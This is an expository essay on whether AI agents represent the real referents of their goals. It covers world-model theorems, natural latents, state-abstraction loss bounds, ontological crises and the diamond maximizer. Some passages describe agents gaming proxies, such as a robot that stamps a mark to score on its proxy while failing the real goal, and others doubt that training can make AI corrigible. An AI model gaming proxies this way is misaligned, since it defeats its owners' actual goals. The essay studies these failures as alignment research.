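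An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 achieves it at least 30% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

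|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Take P = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and n = 101. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the bottom is 100 × 0.5 = 50. The fraction is 0.01, and its square root, 0.1, is the maximum error. So an agent that achieves only half of what is possible on goals this long must still have learned the probability to within ten percentage points.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a lever might drop a token on 30% of pulls. The agent can satisfy its goal by pressing a red button and then getting at most r tokens in ten pulls, or by pressing a blue button and then getting more than r. The chance of at most two tokens is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so the best agent presses blue when r is 2 and red when r is 3. An observer who raises r one at a time sees the switch and infers that the lever works about three times in ten.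 Using more pulls makes the estimate more precise. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains this information. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent may not use it for planning. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent has a separate feature for each probability.

For a missing referent, the theorem is useful in reverse, to infer failure from an inaccurate estimate. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the estimate from the agent's behaviour is 0.65. The formula then implies that the agent has a failure rate of at least about 0.78 on some goal of depth 101 or less. But that goal need not be the one the agent's owner cares about. The proof uses only a small family of n composite goals, all bets of the kind just described, so an agent that misjudges the lever could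 still be excellent at fetching coffee.

An agent can also meet the theorem's standard without knowing how often rare events happen. With P = 0.001 and the other numbers as before, the permitted error is about 0.006, six times the probability. The agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible, or as several times more common than it is. If the goal is to prevent such accidents, general competence is poor evidence that the agent has learned how often they happen.

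Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced with goals of depth 200 or more. Deeper goals reduced the error very little for the least experienced agents, to 0.155 at depth 600. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them, but the procedure still recovered much of the environment.

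These results are less impressive than they look. The probabilities of the twenty possible next states sum to 1, so if the average covers all of them, guessing zero every time would give an average error of only 0.05. The agents also planned from an explicit table of estimated probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour can reveal a model an agent has, but not that an agent built without one would form one.

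#### Hidden states

For missing referents, the most important assumption is that the agent sees everything, since this rules out hidden coins. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and also allows agents that choose at random. Its bound is looser, and it requires a failure rate below 1/2, because an agent that picks between the two bets with equal probability always achieves at least half of what is possible while revealing nothing about the odds. The example with δ = 0.5 therefore holds only for agents that don't randomize.

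This extension is compatible with goal A because knowing how often something happens is different from detecting it. The extension covers worlds in which every state looks the same to the agent, and a competent agent there must still have learned the transition probabilities. In the proof, the agent places its bet and then moves at random, so it needs to know only which bet is more likely to win. Similarly, the robot may know that half the boxes contain a coin without knowing which half. Its failure rate is zero, because no robot with the same input could do better. Anyone judging a system by its failure rate should therefore ask whether the best possible agent it is compared with had the same input or better input.

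Cifuentes also notes that an agent in such a world can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goal concerns the real state and the agent sees only its observations. If the goals concern only the observations, an optimal agent does not need to know the underlying world.

#### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if an agent only ever pursues outcomes of its next action, even a perfect policy contains no useful information about the transition probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best. If it knows that lever 1 beats lever 2, it will always pull lever 1, whether the odds are 90% against 80% or 2% against 1%. A classifier, or a robot that picks one box and stops, is more like this agent than like a long-range planner, so skill at such tasks is weak evidence of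 a wider model of the world.

### Serving a goal through a proxy

A system can also promote a goal through a proxy, without representing the goal's referent. In the earlier warehouse example, 90% of boxes with mark 1 contain a coin, compared with 10% of the others. The owner opens a thousand boxes, notices the pattern, and builds a robot that always picks a box with mark 1. The information about coins came from the owner, who could open boxes, and the robot's rule preserves it.

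The table shows what happens to the same robot in other warehouses. In each, half the boxes have mark 1 and half contain a coin, so random choice succeeds half the time.

| Boxes with mark 1 that contain a coin | Success rate | Bits of optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.32 |

The robot picks a box with mark 1 in every warehouse. Because it cannot detect coins, it gets no sign that they have become scarce, and in the last warehouse it does far worse than it would by picking at random.

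A proxy can also fail because of what the system does. Suppose the robot gets a stamp that prints mark 1. If it stamps the nearest unmarked box and picks that box, it finds a coin only one time in ten, even in the original warehouse. The mark predicted coins because of how the boxes got it, and the robot has found a new way to produce the mark. More computing power makes such discoveries more likely, so it can lower the score on the real goal while raising the score on the proxy.

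Evolution is the largest example of a goal served through proxies. *Genetic fitness* is, roughly, an organism's success in passing its genes to later generations. Rabbits have no concept of it, yet they eat, flee and mate in ways that spread their genes. Rabbits whose hunger and fear helped them produce more surviving offspring passed those dispositions on to more descendants. Natural selection acted on actual reproduction, as the owner acted on actual coins, so the rabbits needed only proxies such as hunger and fear.

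Such proxies fail when conditions change. Newly hatched chicks learn to follow a large moving thing that stays nearby. This is nearly always a parent, but a chick can attach to a human or a glider instead. Humans have had a concept of genetic fitness at least since Darwin, but having the concept did not make fitness their goal. They invented contraception, which lets them pursue sex, the old proxy for fitness, without having offspring.

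#### Can the genome point at a learned concept?

The chick example comes from a dispute about how much crude signals can accomplish. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, compared the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but the programmer cannot know before training where in the network it will form or how it will be encoded. In *Human Values and Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome*, Turner (2022) argued that the genome likewise cannot specify a circuit that responds to thoughts of death, because the concept of death does not form in a predictable place in the brain. Signals from the eye do arrive at predictable places, so the genome could specify a simple detector for cute faces. Turner concluded that hard-wired machinery is fairly simple and that most human values arise through learning.

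As evidence, he cited people blind from birth, whose brains develop a markedly different layout. If caring about others depended on a circuit that relied on the concept of a person being at a fixed place in the brain, blind people should lack some of that care, and they don't. This is evidence against a fixed location, but several replies pointed out that a circuit might find the concept by other means.

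One commenter proposed that a crude innate detector can be active at the same time as a concept the brain is learning, and so become attached to that concept. For example, a chick's detector responds only to something large, near and moving, but the chick ends up with a detailed concept of its parent. Another commenter suggested that the genome could in effect store a few examples of trees and select whichever part of the grown brain responded to them most strongly. Others pointed to signals from inside the body, such as hunger, which evolution had tied to survival long before large brains existed.

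Turner replied that imprinting relies on signals straight from the senses, which he had never called inaccessible. He doubted that such schemes would work reliably for abstract concepts. After one discussion he put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at 8%, and he later lowered it to 3%. A commenter under *The Heritability of Human Values*, a critique of Turner's wider theory, had reservations about his wording but agreed that the innate part is simple. They guessed that the brain's hard-wired rewards could be described in thousands of lines of pseudocode, while an adult's desires would need millions or billions of lines.

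Much of the disagreement is about what counts as access. Both sides accept that simple signals can steer learning towards a rich concept in a normal upbringing. The chick comes to represent its parent and can then follow it in new surroundings. But rabbits never come to represent fitness, so only further selection can correct their proxies when those fail.

### When to expect a concept to be missing

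Testing for every referent takes a lot of work, so it helps to know in advance which ones a system is likely to lack. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, different capable learners tend to arrive at largely the same concepts. If it is right, a capable AI will have counterparts for most of the concepts people use to state their goals.

John Wentworth, one of the hypothesis's main proponents, and David Lorell present some evidence for it in *Natural Latents* (2025). They note that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they did not already have a short list of things the word might mean. Neural networks also appear to contain many concepts that people recognize, and researchers can often merge separately trained networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways.

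This evidence is skewed toward concepts that people share and look for. Researchers who search a network for human concepts will mostly find those, and many networks learn from text and pictures that people made. The evidence is weaker for systems with very different input, or for goals about things that rarely come up in their training.

#### Natural latents

The theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's paper identifies concepts for which agreement is guaranteed. A *latent* here is a quantity that a model infers in order to explain what it observes (the latents of a sparse autoencoder are a different thing). Take two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each may use any latent that meets one requirement:

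- *Mediation.* Once the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂.

Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers, whichever latent Bob has chosen. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent also meets a further condition:

- *Redundancy.* X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

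A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, a measurement of any sizeable region gives the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one region give almost no further information about those in a distant one. So temperature is approximately a natural latent for the two regions.

In outline, the proof starts from mediation, which requires everything X₁ and X₂ have in common to pass through Bob's latent. Alice's latent can be read from either part, so it belongs to what they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. For Alice's latent to follow from his in both cases, it must follow from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

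The result is robust to small errors. Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand, with every bias equally likely at the start. The more common side is nearly always the same in both batches, with real doubt only when the bias is close to one half. On average, someone who has seen one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side is more common in the other. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side is more common in a batch.

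Many pairs of observables have no useful natural latent. Suppose that one of two machines filled each large crate, and that one machine prints mark 1 on 90% of its boxes while the other prints it on 10%. The machine is then a natural latent for the two halves of a crate, because either half is enough to identify the machine, and the halves are independent once the machine is known. A learner that predicts the marks in one half from those in the other, using a latent that meets the mediation condition, must therefore represent the machine in some form. The coin of goal A, however, leaves no trace in any mark or any other box, so redundancy fails and the theorem gives no reason to expect any learner to have a concept of the coin.

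This suggests a rough rule that a referent is unlikely to be missing if it affects many separate parts of what a system has to predict, but may well be missing if it affects only one part or none. The rule applies only where the theorem's conditions hold. A weak system may not predict both parts well, and a system with different sensors may never observe one of them. And although Bob's latent determines Alice's, computing hers from his may take many steps.

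#### Concepts that depend on the mind that uses them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist who proposed the measure of optimization in bits, expects far less agreement. In his view an advanced AI's thoughts will not consist of the concepts that people use. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, identified this as the main source of their differences. If natural abstraction failed completely, he argued, an AI could not even represent what an instruction means, and an AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own alien version of "humans". He gave Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being right on this point. (He added that the realistic danger is a translation that exists but is very long.)

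Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, since electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. He expected less agreement on concepts tied to actions, and least on *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example was "easy to understand". He said that "easiness isn't in the environment", and that an AI with nothing like human effort may have no such concept. It might instead sort problems by which of seven families of methods can solve them. He allowed that this concept might be general enough to have a counterpart, but he regarded human values and *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it, as heavily reflective.

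The electron and the feeling of ease do differ in the way he describes, but his argument is strongest for a system that has little to do with people. For a system that predicts human behaviour, human minds are part of the environment. A commenter under the post argued that such a system would represent human values fairly explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. The same reasoning applies to ease, because whether people find an explanation easy affects how quickly they read it, what they ask afterwards and which mistakes they make. Separate traces like these favour a shared concept, but a warehouse robot has none to learn from.

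The commenter did not expect the system to adopt the values it represents. Yudkowsky thought his larger disagreement with Wentworth was probably also about whether an AI would pursue a goal it represents. He doubted that present training methods could reliably aim an AI at the intended goal, even if the AI contains a good counterpart of it. Wentworth shared that doubt but hoped other techniques could work.

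A tester can check whether a system has a concept of what people find easy. Volunteers read pairs of explanations of the same fact, matched for length and vocabulary, and answer questions that show which version they understood better. If probes on the system's activations cannot predict which version that was, and the system's own choices between the versions are no better than chance, the concept is probably missing, even if the system uses the word "easy" fluently.

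## Judging a goal represented at the wrong level of detail

When probes find something close to the referent, the next step is to compare the system's cells with those of the goal. Two situations belong to the same goal cell if the goal scores them the same. For example, the goal of sorting letters by street has one cell per street. Two questions about pairs of situations are enough to tell how the system's cells relate to the goal's:

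1. Are there two situations that the goal scores differently but the system treats as the same?
2. Are there two situations that the goal scores the same but the system treats as different?

| Question 1 | Question 2 | The system's cells | A clerk sorting by street, who files letters by |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | match the goal's | street |
| no | yes | are finer | house |
| yes | no | are coarser | town |
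| yes | yes | cross the goal's | surname |

Only the first question is about lost information. Let f(x) be the list of feature values for situation x, and g(x) the goal's score. If the answer is no, then

f(x) = f(y) implies g(x) = g(y)

If the goal gives the same score to all situations within each of the system's cells, a table with one row per cell can give the goal's score exactly. This is true when the system's cells are finer than the goal's. The system then only has to merge them, although the rule for merging may be long and hard to find. If at least one cell mixes situations that the goal scores differently, no rule based on the cells can separate them. This happens when the system's cells are coarser than the goal's or cross their boundaries.

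Losing information doesn't always lower the score. A robot that only has to pick good boxes needs just one cell that contains only good boxes. For example, a box might count as good if it has both marks 1 and 2, or both marks 3 and 4. A robot that registers only marks 1 and 2 can then succeed every time by picking boxes with both, even though each of its other cells mixes good and bad boxes.

In a real network, the tester can't take the first question literally. Activations vary continuously, so almost any two inputs produce slightly different activations, and the network's cells would count as finer than those of nearly any goal. The tester can instead check whether a probe reliably separates two groups of situations that the goal scores differently. If a well-run probe fails on one such pair of groups, the tester has reason to suspect that the network has lost information. Even if probes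 succeed on many pairs, the network may still have lost a distinction that nobody tested.

### Goal B and the boxes that are cheap to fetch

Goal B asks for a box with marks 1, 2 and 3, and its robot registers only marks 1 and 2. The robot's best cell contains the boxes with both of these marks. Half of them also have mark 3, so its success rate is 1/2. Two of the sixteen kinds of box satisfy the goal, so random choice succeeds 1/8 of the time. The robot therefore achieves

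log₂ (1/2 ÷ 1/8) = 2 bits

out of the 3 bits (log₂ 8) that a robot with all three marks would achieve. More computation cannot recover the missing bit.

This robot's cells cross the goal's because they mix good boxes with bad ones but also separate two equally useless boxes, one with no marks and one with only mark 1. A yes-or-no goal has only two cells, so a system with strictly coarser cells could not tell any situations apart and would do no better than chance. If the best rule for such a goal scores above chance but below the full score, the system's cells must cross the goal's.

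More detail helps only if it falls on the goal's boundary. If the robot learns to register mark 4, the number of cells doubles from four to eight, but its success rate stays at 1/2. Learning to register mark 3 instead also doubles the number of cells, but the robot then succeeds every time.

The success rate of 1/2 also depends on the robot bringing a fair sample of the boxes in its cell. Suppose the boxes without mark 3 stand near the door, where the robot reaches them first, and it takes the first box it meets that has marks 1 and 2. It now always brings a box without mark 3, so its success rate falls to 0, even though its features and rule have not changed. A random pick from the whole stock would still succeed one time in eight.

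More generally, if a fraction w of the boxes the robot brings have mark 3, its success rate is w and it achieves log₂(8w) bits.

| Share with mark 3 among the boxes brought | Bits of optimization |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 0 |
| 1/100 | −3.6 |

As w approaches 0, the number of bits falls without limit. So the loss depends on what else selects among a cell's members. If a company orders "office chairs" and its purchasing software picks the cheapest, the chairs will be uncomfortable whenever comfort costs money. The better the software is at finding low prices, the worse the chairs will be. A reward that gives every member of a cell the same average score leaves a trained agent open to the same kind of selection.

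The robot could also solve its problem by using each box's distance from the door. If it can register that distance, it has a feature that separates the boxes with mark 3 from the others, and it can succeed every time by going to the back of the warehouse. But someone has to tell it that distant boxes are better, or show it examples, because it otherwise favours near boxes, which take less effort to reach.

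### When merging states preserves the best policy

The robot with the boxes makes only one choice. For systems that act repeatedly, researchers have worked out when merging situations is harmless, usually in a *Markov decision process*. This is an environment with fixed transition probabilities, like the one in the theorem about world models, plus a reward for each action. The reward expresses the goal and lies between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the *discount factor* γ is less than 1. The total discounted reward is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ). The *value* of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from taking that action and then following a given policy.

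*State abstraction* merges states into cells, and the agent then plans as if each cell were a single state. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarize their 2006 proofs about five criteria for merging states. The table lists the criteria from strictest to loosest. Its last column concerns Q-learning, in which an agent learns the values of actions by trial and error.

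| What merged states must share | Does planning with the cells find the best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| rewards, and the chance of moving to each cell | yes | yes |
| the value of every action under every policy | yes | yes |
| the value of every action under the best policy | yes | yes |
| the best action and its value | yes | yes, though its estimates may never settle |
| the best action only | not always | not always |

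As the last row shows, an agent can plan badly even when all the situations in each cell share a best action. Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors. Each door leads to a room with a lever, and pulling the lever is the best action in both rooms, but it gives a reward of 1 in the first room and 0.1 in the second. If the rooms are merged because they share a best action, a robot that plans with the merged model will expect a reward of 0.55 from the lever whichever door it takes. If going through the second door gives an extra reward of 0.01, the robot will choose that door and lose most of the reward it could have had.

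The robot's cells still allow the best policy, which is to take the first door and pull the lever. The robot misses it only because of how it plans, so this mistake is not a limit in the sense used here. Walsh and colleagues note that searching directly among policies may still work. Their own example is a grid world with four variables: the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. The third criterion keeps X, Y and colour, the fourth keeps X and Y, and the fifth keeps only X, which is too little for planning to find the best policy.

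### How much value a near match can lose

In many environments no two states are exactly alike, so exact criteria permit no merging at all. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow small differences. They merge states only if, for every action, the values under the best policy differ by at most ε. The agent finds the best policy for the merged model and follows it in the real environment. Compared with the best possible policy, it loses at most

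2ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps. First, merging replaces the values of similar states with an average, which may be wrong by up to ε. Planning repeats this error at each later step, so the estimated value of an action may be wrong by up to ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε ÷ (1 − γ). Second, the agent may overestimate one action and underestimate the best one, each by this amount, so it may choose an action worse than the best by up to 2ε ÷ (1 − γ). Third, it may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is the bound above.

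With ε = 0.01, the bound gives very different guarantees at different discount factors.

| γ | Most the agent can collect | Loss the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |

At γ = 0.99, the bound permits a loss of twice the most the agent could collect, so it rules nothing out. It is informative only if ε is less than (1 − γ) ÷ 2, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The further ahead an agent looks, the more alike the members of its cells must be for the bound to be informative.

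The guarantee holds from every state, so it covers even the case where the system always encounters the least favourable member of a cell. The robot with goal B lacks this protection. In its best cell, taking a box scores 1 if the box has mark 3 and 0 otherwise, so ε is 1 and the bound offers no guarantee.

To use this criterion, someone must already know the best policy's values, which usually means having solved the problem. Abel and colleagues therefore also give a bound for merging states whose rewards, and whose chances of moving to each cell, differ by at most ε. With N states, the loss is at most

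2ε(1 + γ(N − 1)) ÷ (1 − γ)³

This criterion is easier to check, but its guarantee is much weaker. For 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the loss is about 1,800, although the agent can collect a reward of at most 10. The bound becomes informative only when ε is below about 0.00006.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the bounds allow. Abel and colleagues tested the first criterion in five simulated environments with γ = 0.95. In a grid of 10 rows and 4 columns, where only moves that ended in the top row earned reward, all states in a row had the same values, so merging them cut the number of states from 40 to 10 without reducing the agent's score. In a taxi problem with 626 states, the agent lost nothing at ε = 0.02, where the bound allowed a loss of 16 out of 20. Slightly above that ε, both the number of states and the agent's score fell sharply. Abel and colleagues explain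 that the taxi earns nothing once the cells lose information it needs to deliver its passengers. In a random environment with 100 states, the score declined gradually, because many other policies were nearly as good as the best. The bound doesn't predict which of these patterns will occur.

Bounds also tend to be loose if they ignore how often each member of a cell occurs. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes its own bound as conservative and possibly quite poor, because it depends on which states belong to a cell and not on their weights. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, found benefits in weighting states by how often a suitable policy visits them in the long run. Weighting can matter in the warehouse, where half the boxes in the robot's best cell seem good if the owner judges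 from the whole stock, but none of the boxes the robot brings are good.

A tester who finds that a cell is too coarse rarely needs to split every cell. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) relates part of the loss to how much the best achievable value varies within each cell. This motivates an algorithm that splits some cells and merges others according to the estimated loss. The robot with goal B only needs the cell where marks 1 and 2 are present to be split into boxes with mark 3 and boxes without it.

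### A corridor that turns out to be longer

These bounds assume that the goal assigns a reward to every real state. That assumption fails in an ontological crisis, when someone must first translate the goal into the system's new model. De Blanc proposed a translation method and tried it on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and stays put if it walks into either end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

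De Blanc finds it most plausible that the agent should still go to the right end. He considers the position one step before it a stretch but acceptable, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

His method looks for a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new position j, the map gives the probability φᵢⱼ that it corresponds to old position i. If U₀ is the old utility function, the new one is the weighted average

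U₁(j) = Σᵢ U₀(i) φᵢⱼ

To find a good map, de Blanc requires that each model be able to simulate the other, which takes a second map, ψ, from the old model to the new one. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) The first map translates a position in the new model into the old one, the old model predicts the result of a step, and ψ translates that prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

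Let Tˣ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action x, and let A be the matrix that gives the probability of each observation at each position. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the method chooses φ and ψ to minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over positions. It measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another and is zero if they match. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the two terms with A, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows his description in words.)

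A simple hill-climbing program, which improves a random starting guess in small steps, found several different solutions. This is the best map φ from ten runs:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utility was 1 at position 4 and 0 elsewhere. From the last row of the table, the new utility is therefore 1 at position 5 and 0 elsewhere, so the agent still goes to the right end.

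The method works less well in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent steps left from new position 3 to new position 2. The prediction made through the old model gives this result a probability of only 0.36, and gives the left end 0.51. De Blanc observes that translating a position into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the ends, but the middle position returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28 and is more likely to become either of its neighbours.

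A goal can survive a change of model even if much of the old model does not translate well, but this depends on the goal. For the goal "stand at the right end", the new model's cells are finer than the goal's, since each of the five positions either is the right end or isn't, and merging the other four loses nothing. If the goal were instead to stand at old position 3, the new utilities would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The middle position would count as about half a success because it corresponds partly to old position 3 and partly to old position 2, so the new model's cells cross the goal's.

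De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc, works only for models with a finite number of states, and would take too much computation for large ones. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or models that divide time into steps of different lengths.

The map also cannot reflect why anyone wanted the goal, because it depends only on the structure of the two models. If the agent's owner chose the right end because there is a charger three steps from the left wall, the agent should now stand at position 4, but the method sends it to position 5. In Pärnpuu's variation on the example, the agent can still move only left and right but discovers that its corridor is the second row of a grid. If every row has four squares, it can reach the right edge as before. If the first row has five, it is unclear whether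 "the right end" means the end of the agent's own row or the extra square, which it cannot reach.

### The diamond maximizer

The imaginary diamond-making machine mentioned earlier, which has unlimited computing power, is called the *diamond maximizer*. The entry *Ontology identification problem* on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky started, explains that diamond is a convenient goal because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

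Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about atomic nuclei. They give the machine a model in which every atom is a basic object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal measures diamond by counting the objects of type 6 whose list contains exactly four others of type 6. The machine then learns nuclear physics and adopts a model whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. Nothing in the new model has type 6, so nothing counts as diamond under the old definition.

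The new model draws finer distinctions than the goal does. The machine can still identify every carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and every bond as a pair of shared electrons. It has lost no information and needs only a rule for grouping the new categories into the old ones. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding*. People find the rule for carbon obvious, but according to Arbital, nobody has proposed a general formula for finding such rules.

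#### Choices that the old goal left open

Finer distinctions can also reveal ambiguity in the goal. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but has two more neutrons. Programmers who treated carbon as a basic unit never had to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. If it does, the old model had the right level of detail, but if it doesn't, the old model was always too coarse because it grouped both kinds of carbon together. A tester may therefore be unable to tell whether the old model was too coarse until someone makes the goal more precise.

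Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, where "person" means something we should care about a lot. Chimpanzees have many of the same brain parts as humans, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Someone could know all of this and still not know how much weight to give each similarity and difference.

#### A machine that cannot change its model

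Arbital also describes *AIXI-atomic*, a machine that never adopts the new physics. It is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, but it considers only universes made of classical atoms. When experiments reveal nuclei, the simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. It then tries to make diamonds outside the simulation, and it is unclear what it would do as a result.

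The imagined computer's program describes nuclei well enough to predict AIXI-atomic's observations, so it also describes the real diamonds. But the goal counts only basic carbon atoms, so AIXI-atomic assigns no value to real diamonds. Arbital points out that a machine that modeled nuclei but assigned no value to anything made of them would behave in exactly the same way.

#### Finding the goal in a new model

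Asking its programmers when it is unsure may not help the machine. If its definition of "programmer" also refers to carbon atoms, it may be unable to find any programmers in the new model.

Arbital suggests instead that people write a program to search each new model for something that fits a description. Carbon might be described as a thing that is made of three groups of six smaller things and bonds to four others of its kind in a tetrahedron. The program could then find carbon even if the programmers didn't know in advance where the model stores it. This works only if they understand how the model represents things. The explanations that AIXI considers are arbitrary computer programs, and nobody knows how to look for diamonds in those.

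The problem is more likely to arise from a change in how a machine represents the world than from a change in fundamental physics. A realistic machine would use descriptions at several levels, for example wings when it designs an aircraft and atoms when it does chemistry. According to Arbital, such a machine would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. A tester should therefore recheck how the system's cells relate to the goal's after further training, even if neither the world nor the goal has changed.

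A commenter under the entry argued that the problem comes largely from the choice of example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition directly into the machine's model, which would clearly fail for more complicated goals. If the machine had learned from experience what "programmer" means, it could apply the same learning method again under a new theory of physics, or its concept of a programmer would adjust as its beliefs about physics changed. After six months and several discussions, the commenter still considered this a serious objection and added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised it independently. But the commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

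The objection is persuasive for ordinary cases, since people could recognize diamonds both before and after the discovery of nuclei. But examples from before the discovery give no guidance on how to treat carbon-14 if nobody chose them to show whether neutrons matter.

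## Measuring the loss when a reward does not fit an agent's features

The loss from a mismatch is hard to measure in most systems, because nobody can state the goal exactly or knows the best achievable score. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* is an exception. An agent first explores an environment without any reward, then must act well on whatever reward it is given, with no further training. The experimenter chooses that reward after the agent's features are fixed, so they know the goal exactly and can compare the agent's score with that of another agent trained on the same reward from the start.

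This setting also forbids planning and "substantial computation" once the reward arrives, although *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has defined how much computation is substantial. The agent therefore needs a quick way to process a new reward. Usually it represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, which causes some of the losses described below.

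### Values as weighted sums

Take four positions in a row and an agent that can step left, step right or stay. It has two features: "left half", which is 1 at positions 1 and 2 and 0 elsewhere, and "right half", which is 1 at positions 3 and 4. During exploration the agent can learn how much of each feature it would encounter under a given policy, with later steps discounted. These totals are the policy's *successor features*:

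ψ = expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s. Let γ be 0.9 and let the agent start at position 1. If it walks to position 4 and stays there, its first two steps fall in the left half and count 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. All later steps fall in the right half and count 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1, so ψ = (1.9, 8.1). If it never leaves position 1, ψ = (10, 0).

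If a new reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂, then the value of each policy is the same weighted sum of its successor features, w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂. For example, a reward of 1 for every step in the right half has weights (0, 1), so walking right is worth 8.1 and staying put is worth 0. The agent can choose between the two policies without having seen this reward before.

In the original 2017 version of the method, the agent stores several policies with their successor features, and at each step takes the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. A later version, *universal successor features*, trains one network that takes the weights w as input and returns the successor features of the best policy for those weights.

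### Projecting a reward onto the features

Most rewards are not exact weighted sums of an agent's features. The standard remedy is to find the weights that come closest, by minimizing the average squared error over the states in the training data:

E[(r(s) − w₁φ₁(s) − w₂φ₂(s))²]

The result is the *projection* of the reward onto the features, and the agent pursues it in place of the true reward.

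Suppose the reward is 1 at position 4 and 0 elsewhere, and the data contain all four positions equally often. Each feature covers one half, so its best weight is the average reward in that half, which is 0 on the left and 0.5 on the right.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Projected reward | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Walking to position 4 has the same successor features as stopping at position 3, (1.9, 8.1), so the agent values both at 0.5 × 8.1 = 4.05. Their true values are 7.29 and 0, respectively. The agent's choice between them depends on how it breaks ties. A reward at position 3 alone would have the same projection, so the agent would respond to these opposite goals in the same way. The projection also depends on the data. If the agent had visited position 3 nine times as often as position 4 while exploring, the projected reward in the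 right half would be 0.1 instead of 0.5.

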